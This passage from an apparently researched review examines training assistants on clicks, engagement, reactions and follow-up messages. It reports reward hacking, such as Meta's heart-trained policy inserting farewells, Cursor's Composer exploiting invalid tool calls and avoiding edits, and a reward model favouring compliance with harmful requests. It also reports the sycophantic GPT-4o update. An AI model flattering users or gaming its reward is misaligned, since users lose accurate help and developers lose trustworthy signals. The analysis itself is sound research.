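| Predicted click rates | +60.2% | 91.2 | 65.7 |
| Full method, which also rewards diversity | +70.4% | 94.6 | 86.0 |

People also skip good suggestions, so raw clicks mislabel many pairs. The click predictor reduces this problem by averaging over such skips. But training on its scores alone produced suggestions with little variety, because those with high click rates tend to resemble each other. *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025), by the same team, reports that the team's click predictor also gave higher scores to longer suggestions.

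ByteDance directly tested ranking transfer on its assistant Cici. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 950,000 pairs of clicked and ignored suggestions. They tested the models on clicks from the same period, on clicks from four weeks later, and on suggestions from that later week written by a different policy.

| Reward model | Same period | Four weeks later | Four weeks later, different policy |
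|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion parameters | 66.8% | 67.5% | 58.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, 32 billion | 67.3% | 68.3% | 60.1% |
| Paired, 8 billion | 69.5% | 66.1% | 56.3% |
| Gaussian, 8 billion | 67.0% | 67.7% | 59.0% |

The passage of four weeks made little difference, but switching to a new policy to generate the suggestions removed about half of each model's advantage over guessing. The users, the button and the product were the same, so this looks like response shift. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the new policy had trained on suggestions that a reward model had already selected, making its own suggestions closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

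The Gaussian model in the last row was the team's attempt to cope with this. It gives each suggestion an average score μ and an uncertainty σ, and predicts that users will prefer suggestion A to B with probability

sigmoid[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_A² + σ_B²))]

If A scores one point higher and both uncertainties are zero, the prediction is the usual 73%. It falls to 68% if both uncertainties are 1, and to 59% if both are 3. The model's uncertainty was appropriately higher for the new policy's suggestions. During reinforcement learning, the team subtracted the uncertainty, σ, from the reward so that the policy would favor suggestions with less uncertain scores.

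They also penalized text that the original model would have found improbable. Without this penalty, the policy sometimes produced malformed strings that scored well, and its advantage over the prompted baseline in an expert-reviewed quality test fell from 80 points to 40. In a live test, the complete system raised the click rate by 34% over the baseline. Fine-tuning on clicked suggestions alone raised it by 25%, and reinforcement learning added about 7% relative to the fine-tuned model.

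*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that gave predicted clicks a weight of 0.4 and a language model's checklist of quality criteria a weight of 0.6. The system raised the click rate by 48% over prompting, but a higher click rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were better, so human judgments are useful too. Removing the checklist reduced the share of suggestions that passed a similar checklist from 88% to 62%. When the researchers removed the clicks instead, human judges preferred the full system's suggestions by a net margin of 11 percentage points, so the clicks contained some information about quality that the checklist missed.

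Clicks also overrepresent the people who use a product most. *InitGen* (2026) describes an assistant in which very active users supplied a large share of the feedback. Weighting the training examples by user activity raised the click rate by 5.7%.

Clicks can improve other kinds of writing too. Facebook lets advertisers test several texts for one ad while the image, title and audience stay the same, which removes many of the problems with ordinary click data. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) turned the results of such tests into preference pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train a model that rewrites ads. The training still needed a length penalty because the model tended to write long ads.

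In a ten-week randomized test with about 35,000 advertisers, those given the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those given a model trained only to imitate good ads (p = 0.03). The reward model had learned from ads written by people and was then applied to machine-written ads, so the signal carried over to a different kind of response. But the reward and the result were both based on the same action, Facebook users clicking on ads. The researchers treat clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a precise measure.

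None of these experiments trained an assistant's answers on clicks. That would work only if the qualities that make people click on a text also made an answer useful. An ad or a suggested question succeeds by making the reader want to see what comes next. If a developer rewarded clicks on the sources below an answer, an assistant asked how to undo a git commit could score well by writing "There are two ways, and one can delete your work" and leaving the commands to the linked page. It would get fewer clicks if it gave the right command straight away.

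### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Recommendation feeds supply a different kind of reward, which is whether people stay and come back. The most detailed public test of this in a chatbot comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, collected three kinds of labels from these conversations without hiring annotators:

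- **Continuation:** a response is good if the user sends at least a set number of further messages.
- **No retry:** a response is good if the user doesn't press the button that generates a replacement.
- **Stars:** a response is good if the user gives it at least a set number of stars out of four.

The team trained small reward models on these labels and used them for best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 4, from a 6-billion-parameter chatbot. In the main experiment, they assigned new users to the chatbot with one of three reward models or none, and followed the users for thirty days.

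| Reward label | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All three rewards brought more people back, so within this app the labels worked as the company intended. But the label that increased conversation length the most had the smallest effect on retention. The margins of error on the retention figures are around 4.5 points, so the difference between 12.1% and 24.7% could be partly due to chance. Even so, the results don't support using conversation length as a stand-in for retention, let alone for the quality of the responses. The paper is also an unfinished draft, and some of its numbers are still placeholders such as "X%".

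The star ratings helped little. Users gave four stars to 84% of the responses they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. A model trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad responses matters more than finding excellent ones, which may also be why the retry label worked so well for retention.

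A reward model also made conversations with a second chatbot about 33% longer, compared with 37% for the original. The second chatbot had the same base model but different fine-tuning. This is some evidence of optimization transfer between two chatbots in one app, if longer conversations are the goal. In the same experiments, adding two seconds of delay shortened conversations by 6%, so conversation length depends on more than wording.

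Longer conversations are a plausible goal for an entertainment app, but for a general assistant the continuation label can be backwards. Suppose a response is labeled "good" if the user sends two more messages and "bad" otherwise. If the assistant correctly explains how to undo a git commit, and the user runs the command and leaves, the response is labeled "bad". If the command is wrong and the user writes "that didn't work" and then "still broken", the response is labeled "good". The label is only valid if people keep talking because the last response was good, and that assumption fails whenever they came to finish a task.

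Retention avoids this mistake, since people come back to a tool that solves their problems, but they may also come back out of loneliness or habit. Irvine and colleagues did not report how users rated the resulting conversations, or whether anyone felt better off for having them.

Other research gives reasons for concern but is inconclusive. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, cites a four-week randomized study by Fang and colleagues that linked heavier chatbot use to greater emotional dependence. The features the researchers varied had limited direct effects, so the link may partly reflect heavier use by people already prone to dependence. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots used for mental health support, describes reliance that escalated well before users reached acute distress. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimized for well-being, argues that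 companies measure immediate satisfaction because longer-term outcomes are hard to turn into training signals. To find out whether an engagement reward causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots trained with or without it, then measure both well-being and return visits.

Little is publicly known about how other companion apps train their models. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Replika said in 2023 that it intended to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper could not confirm that other companion apps use this method.

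Shopping offers a somewhat better check on engagement because people eventually spend money. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system, trained partly on click-based rewards, that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a thirty-day test, the company reported 10.3% more orders from the suggestions and a 3.7% rise in the share of users who returned within a week. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the click reward contributed. Orders also measure the benefit to the shop better than the benefit to the customer, who might have been happier repairing something they already owned.

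### Support agents as judges

In customer support, a company can ask its own agents to judge a model's replies while they work. Airbnb tried this with 40 agents serving customers in the United States. In the pilot, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, the model drafted two replies to each customer message from the company's help articles and policies. The agents supplied four kinds of feedback:

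1. which reply they preferred, and how strongly
2. whether they used it, and why
3. whether the documents behind it were relevant
4. what information was missing

They did this for more than 5,000 cases. The team used the feedback to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. It then compared the results with an older process in which people annotated past conversations in spreadsheets.

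| Measure | Before | Older annotation process | Agents' live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's replies 60% of the time and the old model's 33%. Agents also used the retrained model's drafts somewhat more often. This is reasonable evidence that, within the support desk, training on agents' feedback improves replies as judged by agents. The helpfulness score is weaker evidence, because it comes from automated judges that agree with the company's experts only about 80% of the time.

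In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that training on the replies agents clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only the preferred replies that the agent had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Agents may look more carefully at a reply they are about to send than at one they merely like. Developers reusing such data could find the record of what agents sent more useful than the record of what they preferred.

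The gains also depended heavily on the model. With the same feedback, helpfulness rose from 0.38 to 0.61 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for one with 70 billion. Current assistants are much stronger than either, so a developer should not expect a gain as large as the smaller model's.

All of these tests used Airbnb's own support cases, in English. Nobody tested the trained model or its feedback on general requests, so the pilot provides no direct evidence of transfer to another interface in any of the three senses. Customers did not judge the replies, and the team leaves measuring customer satisfaction and time to resolution to future work.

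Reward signals from customer support would help a general assistant only where the replies that suit the company also suit the user. Habits such as checking the relevant document and noticing missing information may well carry over, but deferring to the company's rules would be a problem. If a traveler asks a general assistant whether the law entitles them to a refund, a reply that only restates the booking site's cancellation policy doesn't answer the question.

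The risk would be greater if a developer replaced agents' careful judgments with a signal that is easier to collect, such as whether the case stayed closed. Suppose there are two ways to reply to 100 customers. The first solves the problem for 80 of them and invites the other 20 to write back. Of those, 15 do, so 85 cases stay closed. The second solves the problem for only 60 but ends with "We now consider this matter resolved". Only 10 of the other 40 write back, so 90 cases stay closed. A policy trained on this reward would learn the second way, and a general assistant trained on it would learn to discourage follow-up questions. Checking whether the customer later opened a new case about the same problem would catch only some of these failures.

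## What happens when users' reactions inside an AI product become the reward?

Developers can avoid some of these problems by collecting feedback from users inside an AI assistant. The requests and responses then resemble those the trained model will receive and produce, which keeps prompt shift and response shift small. But most users write another message or leave, and few press a heart or a thumb. Their reasons for doing any of these often have little to do with whether the answer was right.

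### What follow-up messages reveal

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and OpenAI's GPT models. They first had a language model sort 10,000 of these messages. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Of the neutral messages the team read, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous response. A user may change the subject after a good response or a bad one, just as a user may not copy a response whether it is good or bad, which is the ambiguity Wang and colleagues tried to resolve with ImplicitRM.

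To build the training data, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave each follow-up one of five labels: rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. Two clean-up steps followed:

1. The team looked for hidden approval among the neutral messages. If a neutral message was close in meaning to a positive one at most two turns away, they relabeled it as positive. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive set by 29%. The team had checked the idea on only 20 cases, and it held in 90% of them.
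2. gpt-oss-120b looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, such as a refusal to help with a crime. This corrected about 572 labels.

The team dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 labeled responses.

When a user's message is unclear, the instructions let gpt-oss-120b assess the response itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection, so the labels are not purely the users' judgments. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The 29% figure implies about 55,000 positive labels, or roughly 30% of the dataset, whereas only one in 18 opinionated messages in the first sample was positive. A broader definition of approval probably explains much of the difference, but the reward model may also have learned some of gpt-oss-120b's opinions.

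Each label describes one response, so there are no preference pairs. Peng and colleagues therefore replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with an *ordinal* loss, which uses the order of the labels. They numbered the four remaining labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the reward model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the three correct yes-or-no answers. The score is

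R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

If the three probabilities for a git answer are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, the average label under the model's predictions. The loss is 0.72 if the user's actual label is 3, 1.13 if it is 2 and 3.32 if it is 1, so larger mistakes produce a larger loss. The loss does not require the labels to be evenly spaced, although the score counts each step as one point.

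The table compares the resulting 8-billion-parameter model with two reward models that other teams trained on preference pairs.

| Test | ArmoRM, 8 billion | INF-ORM, 70 billion | WildReward, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 55.8 | 54.0 | 69.7 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 60.6 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| Choosing correct answers | 60.6 | 64.4 | 65.6 |
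| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 70.2 | 66.0 |

WildReward did best on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where style and length point toward the wrong response. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. WildReward's ranking transfer to Chatbot Arena votes was less impressive. It scored 62.5%, almost the same as the 62.8% of a similarly sized model trained on Stack Exchange votes. The two models have different starting points, so the comparison is rough, but collecting feedback inside a chat product did not give WildReward an obvious advantage in predicting chat users' votes.

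The team also used WildReward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 20,000 prompts, the Llama model wrote eight responses during training, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. When the model wrote all its responses before training began, the average reached only 58.6. Scores rose most on the two open-ended writing benchmarks, but a language model assigned those scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would have preferred the newly trained model.

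### 572 labels about refusals

The refusal check changed only 0.3% of the labels but had a large effect on which responses the reward model preferred. Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without one or both of the clean-up steps, then tested it on pairs of responses to harmful requests, where the right choice was the refusal, and to harmless requests, where the right choice was the answer.

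| Training data | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-up steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the search for hidden approval | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the refusal check, the reward model usually scored complying with harmful requests above refusing them. This is probably because justified refusals are rare in the data, so a few hundred complaints can make up most of the training signal about them. The corrected labels also lowered accuracy on harmless requests by 25 points, because the reward model became much more likely to favor needless refusals. A developer who looked only at the first column would miss this. The exact numbers seem unstable, since leaving out the search for hidden approval, which has nothing to do with refusals, lowered the figure in the first column by 22 points.

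Complaints about refusals are only a small part of negative feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the Chatbot Arena website. Refusals were about equally common whether the user's reaction was positive, negative or neither. This is compatible with the WildReward result because refusals can have little effect on the overall statistics and still determine how a reward model treats harmful requests.

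Praise can cause the same bias. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. If developers count that praise as a sign of quality, they reward the model for answering those requests.

### Using the content of a complaint

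Whether a message counts as feedback depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues included messages in which users rephrased a request or asked for something that was missing. By that definition, 30 of the 34 second messages (88%) they labeled by hand in WildChat conversations were feedback. Peng and colleagues, who counted automatically, found feedback in 18% of follow-ups. A user who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" may be pointing out a fault in the chart or suggesting an improvement they just thought of.

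Such a message at least shows what the user wants, which a score of 1 or 2 does not. To test whether this information is useful, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to requests that had drawn complaints. They gave it both the request and the complaint in one version, and only the request in the other. They fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations per setting. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The table shows the results for WildChat data.

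| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised responses made likelier, criticized ones less likely | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint visible | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

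Seeing the user's complaint helped both Vicuna and Mistral on the short questions in MT-Bench and hurt both on the complex ones in WildBench. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it again hurt both models on WildBench but helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since new responses to random requests gave much of the benefit on MT-Bench and the best score on WildBench.

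Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a git command, gets it, and then asks for an explanation. A response written with knowledge of the second message will contain both the command and the explanation. A model trained on many such responses may start adding explanations that nobody requested. These help when a question is vague but hurt when the instructions are complete.

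*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to train a model on users' complaints without a stronger model. In its example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and objects. The method shows the model the objection and measures how likely the model would then be to write each word of its original response. Training discourages the words that the objection made less likely. Ideally, this discourages the extra words but not the "yes", whereas a single low score would count against the whole response.

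### Users who say thanks for a failure

All these methods can go wrong if they treat politeness as approval. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026), a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, it was fine-tuned on the attempts that a second model had judged successful from the customer's reaction. When the true outcomes were used instead of those judgments, the small model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 after two weeks.

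The simulated customers sometimes gave up politely, with messages like "thank you so much for trying". One version of the reaction reader classified such messages as praise. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three of these failures on the first night. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, and it had mostly stopped buying anything. An earlier reader, trained mainly on WildReward's data, also classified a polite message from a customer giving up as full praise, with more than 90% confidence.

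Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether a message gives a clear verdict on the result. When users gave up or complained politely, it misread 1.0% of their messages as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier reader. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most a tenth of their training examples were failures. The new reader accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the program used the true outcomes. Kongsilp did not establish whether this scarcity caused the decline.

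A better reader can't help when the customer doesn't know the outcome. In a second test, the model handled airline and retail requests for customers who couldn't see the database that showed whether it had made the right changes. Of the conversations the reader accepted, 80% were failures for which the customer had sincerely thanked the agent. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days. The rate also fell, to 13%, with training only on true successes, so mistaken thanks may not explain the whole decline. With three runs in each condition, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

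These models are very small by current standards, and Kongsilp designed the shop's customers, so the failure rates may be very different in a real product. But real users also thank assistants for work they can't check. A follow-up message is a better reward signal for a git command that fails immediately than for one that silently deletes a file the user won't need until next month.

### Hearts in Meta's assistant

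When users click a reaction button, researchers don't have to interpret a message, but they also don't learn why the user reacted. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict Love reactions, or hearts, using a million responses. Because only 0.1% of messages receive a heart, they raised the share to 10% in the training data. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to come back. Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of using the assistant in the second week, though this doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring people back.

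On new conversations, the reward model scored a response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely reward a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counter it. They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight on the heart reward.

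| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The zero point of these scores is arbitrary, so the 0.25 gap in helpfulness at the larger weight is easier to interpret than the 16% fall. If the gap were the same for every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that annotators prefer the original policy's response 56% of the time. At the smaller weight, it would predict 52%. These losses are modest, but safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights.

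Phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" are the clearest case of reward hacking. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the policy with the larger weight said goodbye each time. The paper reports no visible hacking by the policy with the smaller weight, but it also said "bye" almost three times as often as the original. Both new policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

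The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts did not indicate that this would happen. None of the ten versions used to calculate it had been trained on the heart reward, so none had an incentive to add farewells. The test therefore provided little evidence about how a policy optimized for high scores would behave.

More fundamentally, good predictions did not prevent the hack because hearts were an incomplete measure of what Meta wanted. The heart model's average score rose by 18% at the smaller weight and 33% at the larger one. Actual hearts rose by 9.7% (95% confidence interval 1% to 19%) and 28% (19% to 37%), so the predictions were roughly right even for the policy that hacked the reward.

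The farewells probably explain little of the increase. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would increase hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the rest of the 28% increase came mainly from a more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A developer could filter out "bye" and keep nearly all of the increase, but would still not know whether the cheerful answers were better.

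A later report on Meta's social chatbots is more skeptical about using such predictions as rewards. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, call them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and skip the clarifying question that made it possible, so the reward favors long answers over questions.
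- Many reactions come at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score the activity instead of the response.
- Reward models rely too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier messages.

Nie and colleagues now use predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation only to help choose examples for fine-tuning, and rely mainly on annotators' preferences. Those preferences can also be misleading. In one release, a reward model trained on them favored the new version over the old one in 70.7% of comparisons, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the new version's predicted win rate below 65%, because a very large predicted improvement may be a sign of over-optimization.

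### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

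This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new reward can do this even if the main one stays the same. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.4 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs ratings. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the honest response scores 0.15 higher overall. If they count equally, the flattering one scores 0.1 higher.

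OpenAI describes this as an early assessment. The update also added more recent data and changed how the model used memories of past conversations. The company does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy it caused.

Its account is clearer about why the tests missed the problem. The offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These tests usually measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The A/B test therefore relied partly on the same kind of reaction that had gone into the model's reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and the test counts it as an improvement.

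Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users' reactions were positive. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the A/B results look good.

Evidence from another assistant also suggests that a thumbs-up can reward responses that harm the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This compares different conversations,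 so it does not show that the same users would have rated a more careful response lower.

Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it. A rating given when they received the draft would have missed this regret. Collecting ratings later would not always help, because most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still held those beliefs.

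### Live training at Cursor

If slow tests miss such problems, developers could instead train continuously on live use and correct errors as they appear. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes such a system at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and the coding model Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model, runs its standard tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained, which limits response shift.

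In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error. The faster responses may have made users less likely to complain, so the drop in dissatisfied messages doesn't necessarily reflect better code. Still, the results are some evidence of optimization transfer within one product. Whether an edit stays in the code is a more demanding measure than a thumbs-up, because programmers usually run their code and remove what doesn't work.

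Training also produced two hacks, both caused by how Cursor recorded events. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, normal attempts received negative rewards and became less likely, while invalid calls received no reward or penalty and so became more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

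In the second hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a response without an edit could not earn a penalty for bad code. The rate of editing fell sharply. At Meta, thumbs-up reactions had instead favored long answers over questions. Whether a question helps depends on the request, but in both products the incentive came from which events the company recorded.

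Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such hacks more likely but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward accurately reflects what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

The second claim is true by definition, but it assumes the problem doesn't exist. The GPT-4o episode gives the first claim some support, because user feedback helped OpenAI recognize the model's problem within about two days of the full release. But users in the earlier A/B test had not exposed it, and everyone on ChatGPT had the model by the time OpenAI acted. The hearts at Meta are a clearer counterexample to the first claim, because live users rewarded the policy that hacked the reward.

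Cursor's examples support a narrower version of the argument. Users could presumably see that Composer was asking questions instead of editing, but the reward did not record their annoyance. Cursor says it caught this hack through monitoring. For live use to expose a hack, users have to notice the failure, their reaction has to reach the company's records, and someone has to look at a measure other than the reward. Users notice failures in code more often than in personal advice, because a program that crashes is hard to mistake for a good answer. But a security flaw in code that runs without errors could stay in the project for months, and Cursor would count the edit as successful.

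## Does a reward model for single written replies work for long conversations, agents and speech?

Most preference data comes from judges comparing two final replies to the same conversation. Assistants now also hold long conversations, carry out tasks with tools and speak, so developers often apply reward models to kinds of output that the judges never compared. This is mostly response shift, because users may want the same help as before, but the reward model has to score a whole conversation, a record of actions or a voice.

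### What a comparison of two replies leaves out

A judge who compares two replies doesn't see what the user does next, so they can't tell whether a clarifying question would have prevented a problem or a confident answer would have caused one. The earlier part of the conversation usually comes from a dataset, so it doesn't contain the policy's own mistakes and habits. The judge may notice that a reply contradicts the previous message, but not that the policy starts every message the same way.

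Suppose 40% of the people who ask how to undo a git commit have already shared it. Reply A gives and clearly explains the `git reset` command. Reply B asks, "Have you pushed it yet?" Judges who see only these two replies might well prefer A, because B doesn't contain an answer. If they choose A 73% of the time, a reward model will learn to score it 1.0 higher, say 1.2 against 0.2.

A solved problem could score 1, minus 0.1 for an extra exchange, while an outcome where the user resets a shared commit and has to fix the resulting problems could score 0.2.

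| First reply | Commit not shared (60%) | Commit shared (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: command at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| B: question first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The reply that is better on its own leads to a worse conversation on average. A fixed bonus for questions would not solve this, because whether to ask depends on how likely it is that the asker has shared the commit. If fewer than one asker in eight had shared it, answering at once would be better. A bonus would also encourage needless questions, as Cursor's reward did by accident. In this example, the policy could give both commands and explain when to use each, but that becomes unwieldy when the answer depends on several unknown details.

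Averaging the reward model's scores over the conversation doesn't solve this either, because the policy can earn a high score for causing a problem and another for fixing it. If A goes wrong and the policy then explains the repair well, the two replies might score 1.2 each. Asking the question and then giving the correct command would score 0.2 and 1.2, for an average of only 0.7.

### Pairs that differ over several turns

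In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that standard preference datasets teach reward models too little about conversations, because most pairs either have a single turn or differ only in the last one. The Bradley-Terry formula shows what is missing. The score of a conversation can be split into two parts:

r(conversation) = h(history) + g(last reply, given the history)

If both conversations in a pair have the same history, any score term h that depends only on the history is the same for both and cancels out of the difference between their scores. Training on such a pair teaches the reward model which last reply is better, but not how to score the earlier turns.

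Li and colleagues generated pairs without this limitation, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to play both the user and the assistant:

1. They took the opening of a conversation from an existing dataset, cut off at a random turn.
2. Gemini continued it in two versions, for up to five turns.
3. In the better version, the assistant answered each message normally.
4. In the worse version, the assistant first invented a request similar to the user's and then answered that one instead. Only the answer stayed in the conversation.

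In the worse version, someone who asks how to undo a commit might get a good explanation of how to rename one, and then on the next turn another related answer that doesn't address the question. Both versions are fluent, so the reward model can't tell them apart by fluency alone.

The team added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They then used it to choose the best of two, four or eight replies at each turn of a three-turn conversation with a simulated user. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting conversations to those guided by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the margin generally grew with the number of replies. On RewardBench, which consists mostly of single-turn tests, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 78.6% to 82.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from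 91.9% to 91.6%.

These results are encouraging but don't show that the multi-turn contrasts were responsible. The new reward model also had 42% more training data, and the team did not compare it with one trained on the same number of extra pairs that differed only in the last turn. In the conversation test, the reward model always chose between replies to the same history, so h dropped out there too. The improvement must have come from better judgment of the next reply. Learning to spot answers to the wrong question could explain this improvement and perhaps the gain in reasoning.

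The same language model, Gemini, wrote the new pairs, played the user and judged the conversations. The test is therefore evidence that ranking transfers to Gemini's judgments of conversations, and people may judge them differently. The method also teaches only one kind of failure, near misses, so a reward model could learn to penalize them without learning when a clarifying question is worth asking.

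### Reward hacking with a simulated patient

Another approach keeps the reward model but trains the policy on whole conversations. The policy then has to continue from its own replies, and the reward model can detect when the policy repeats itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in clinical counseling.

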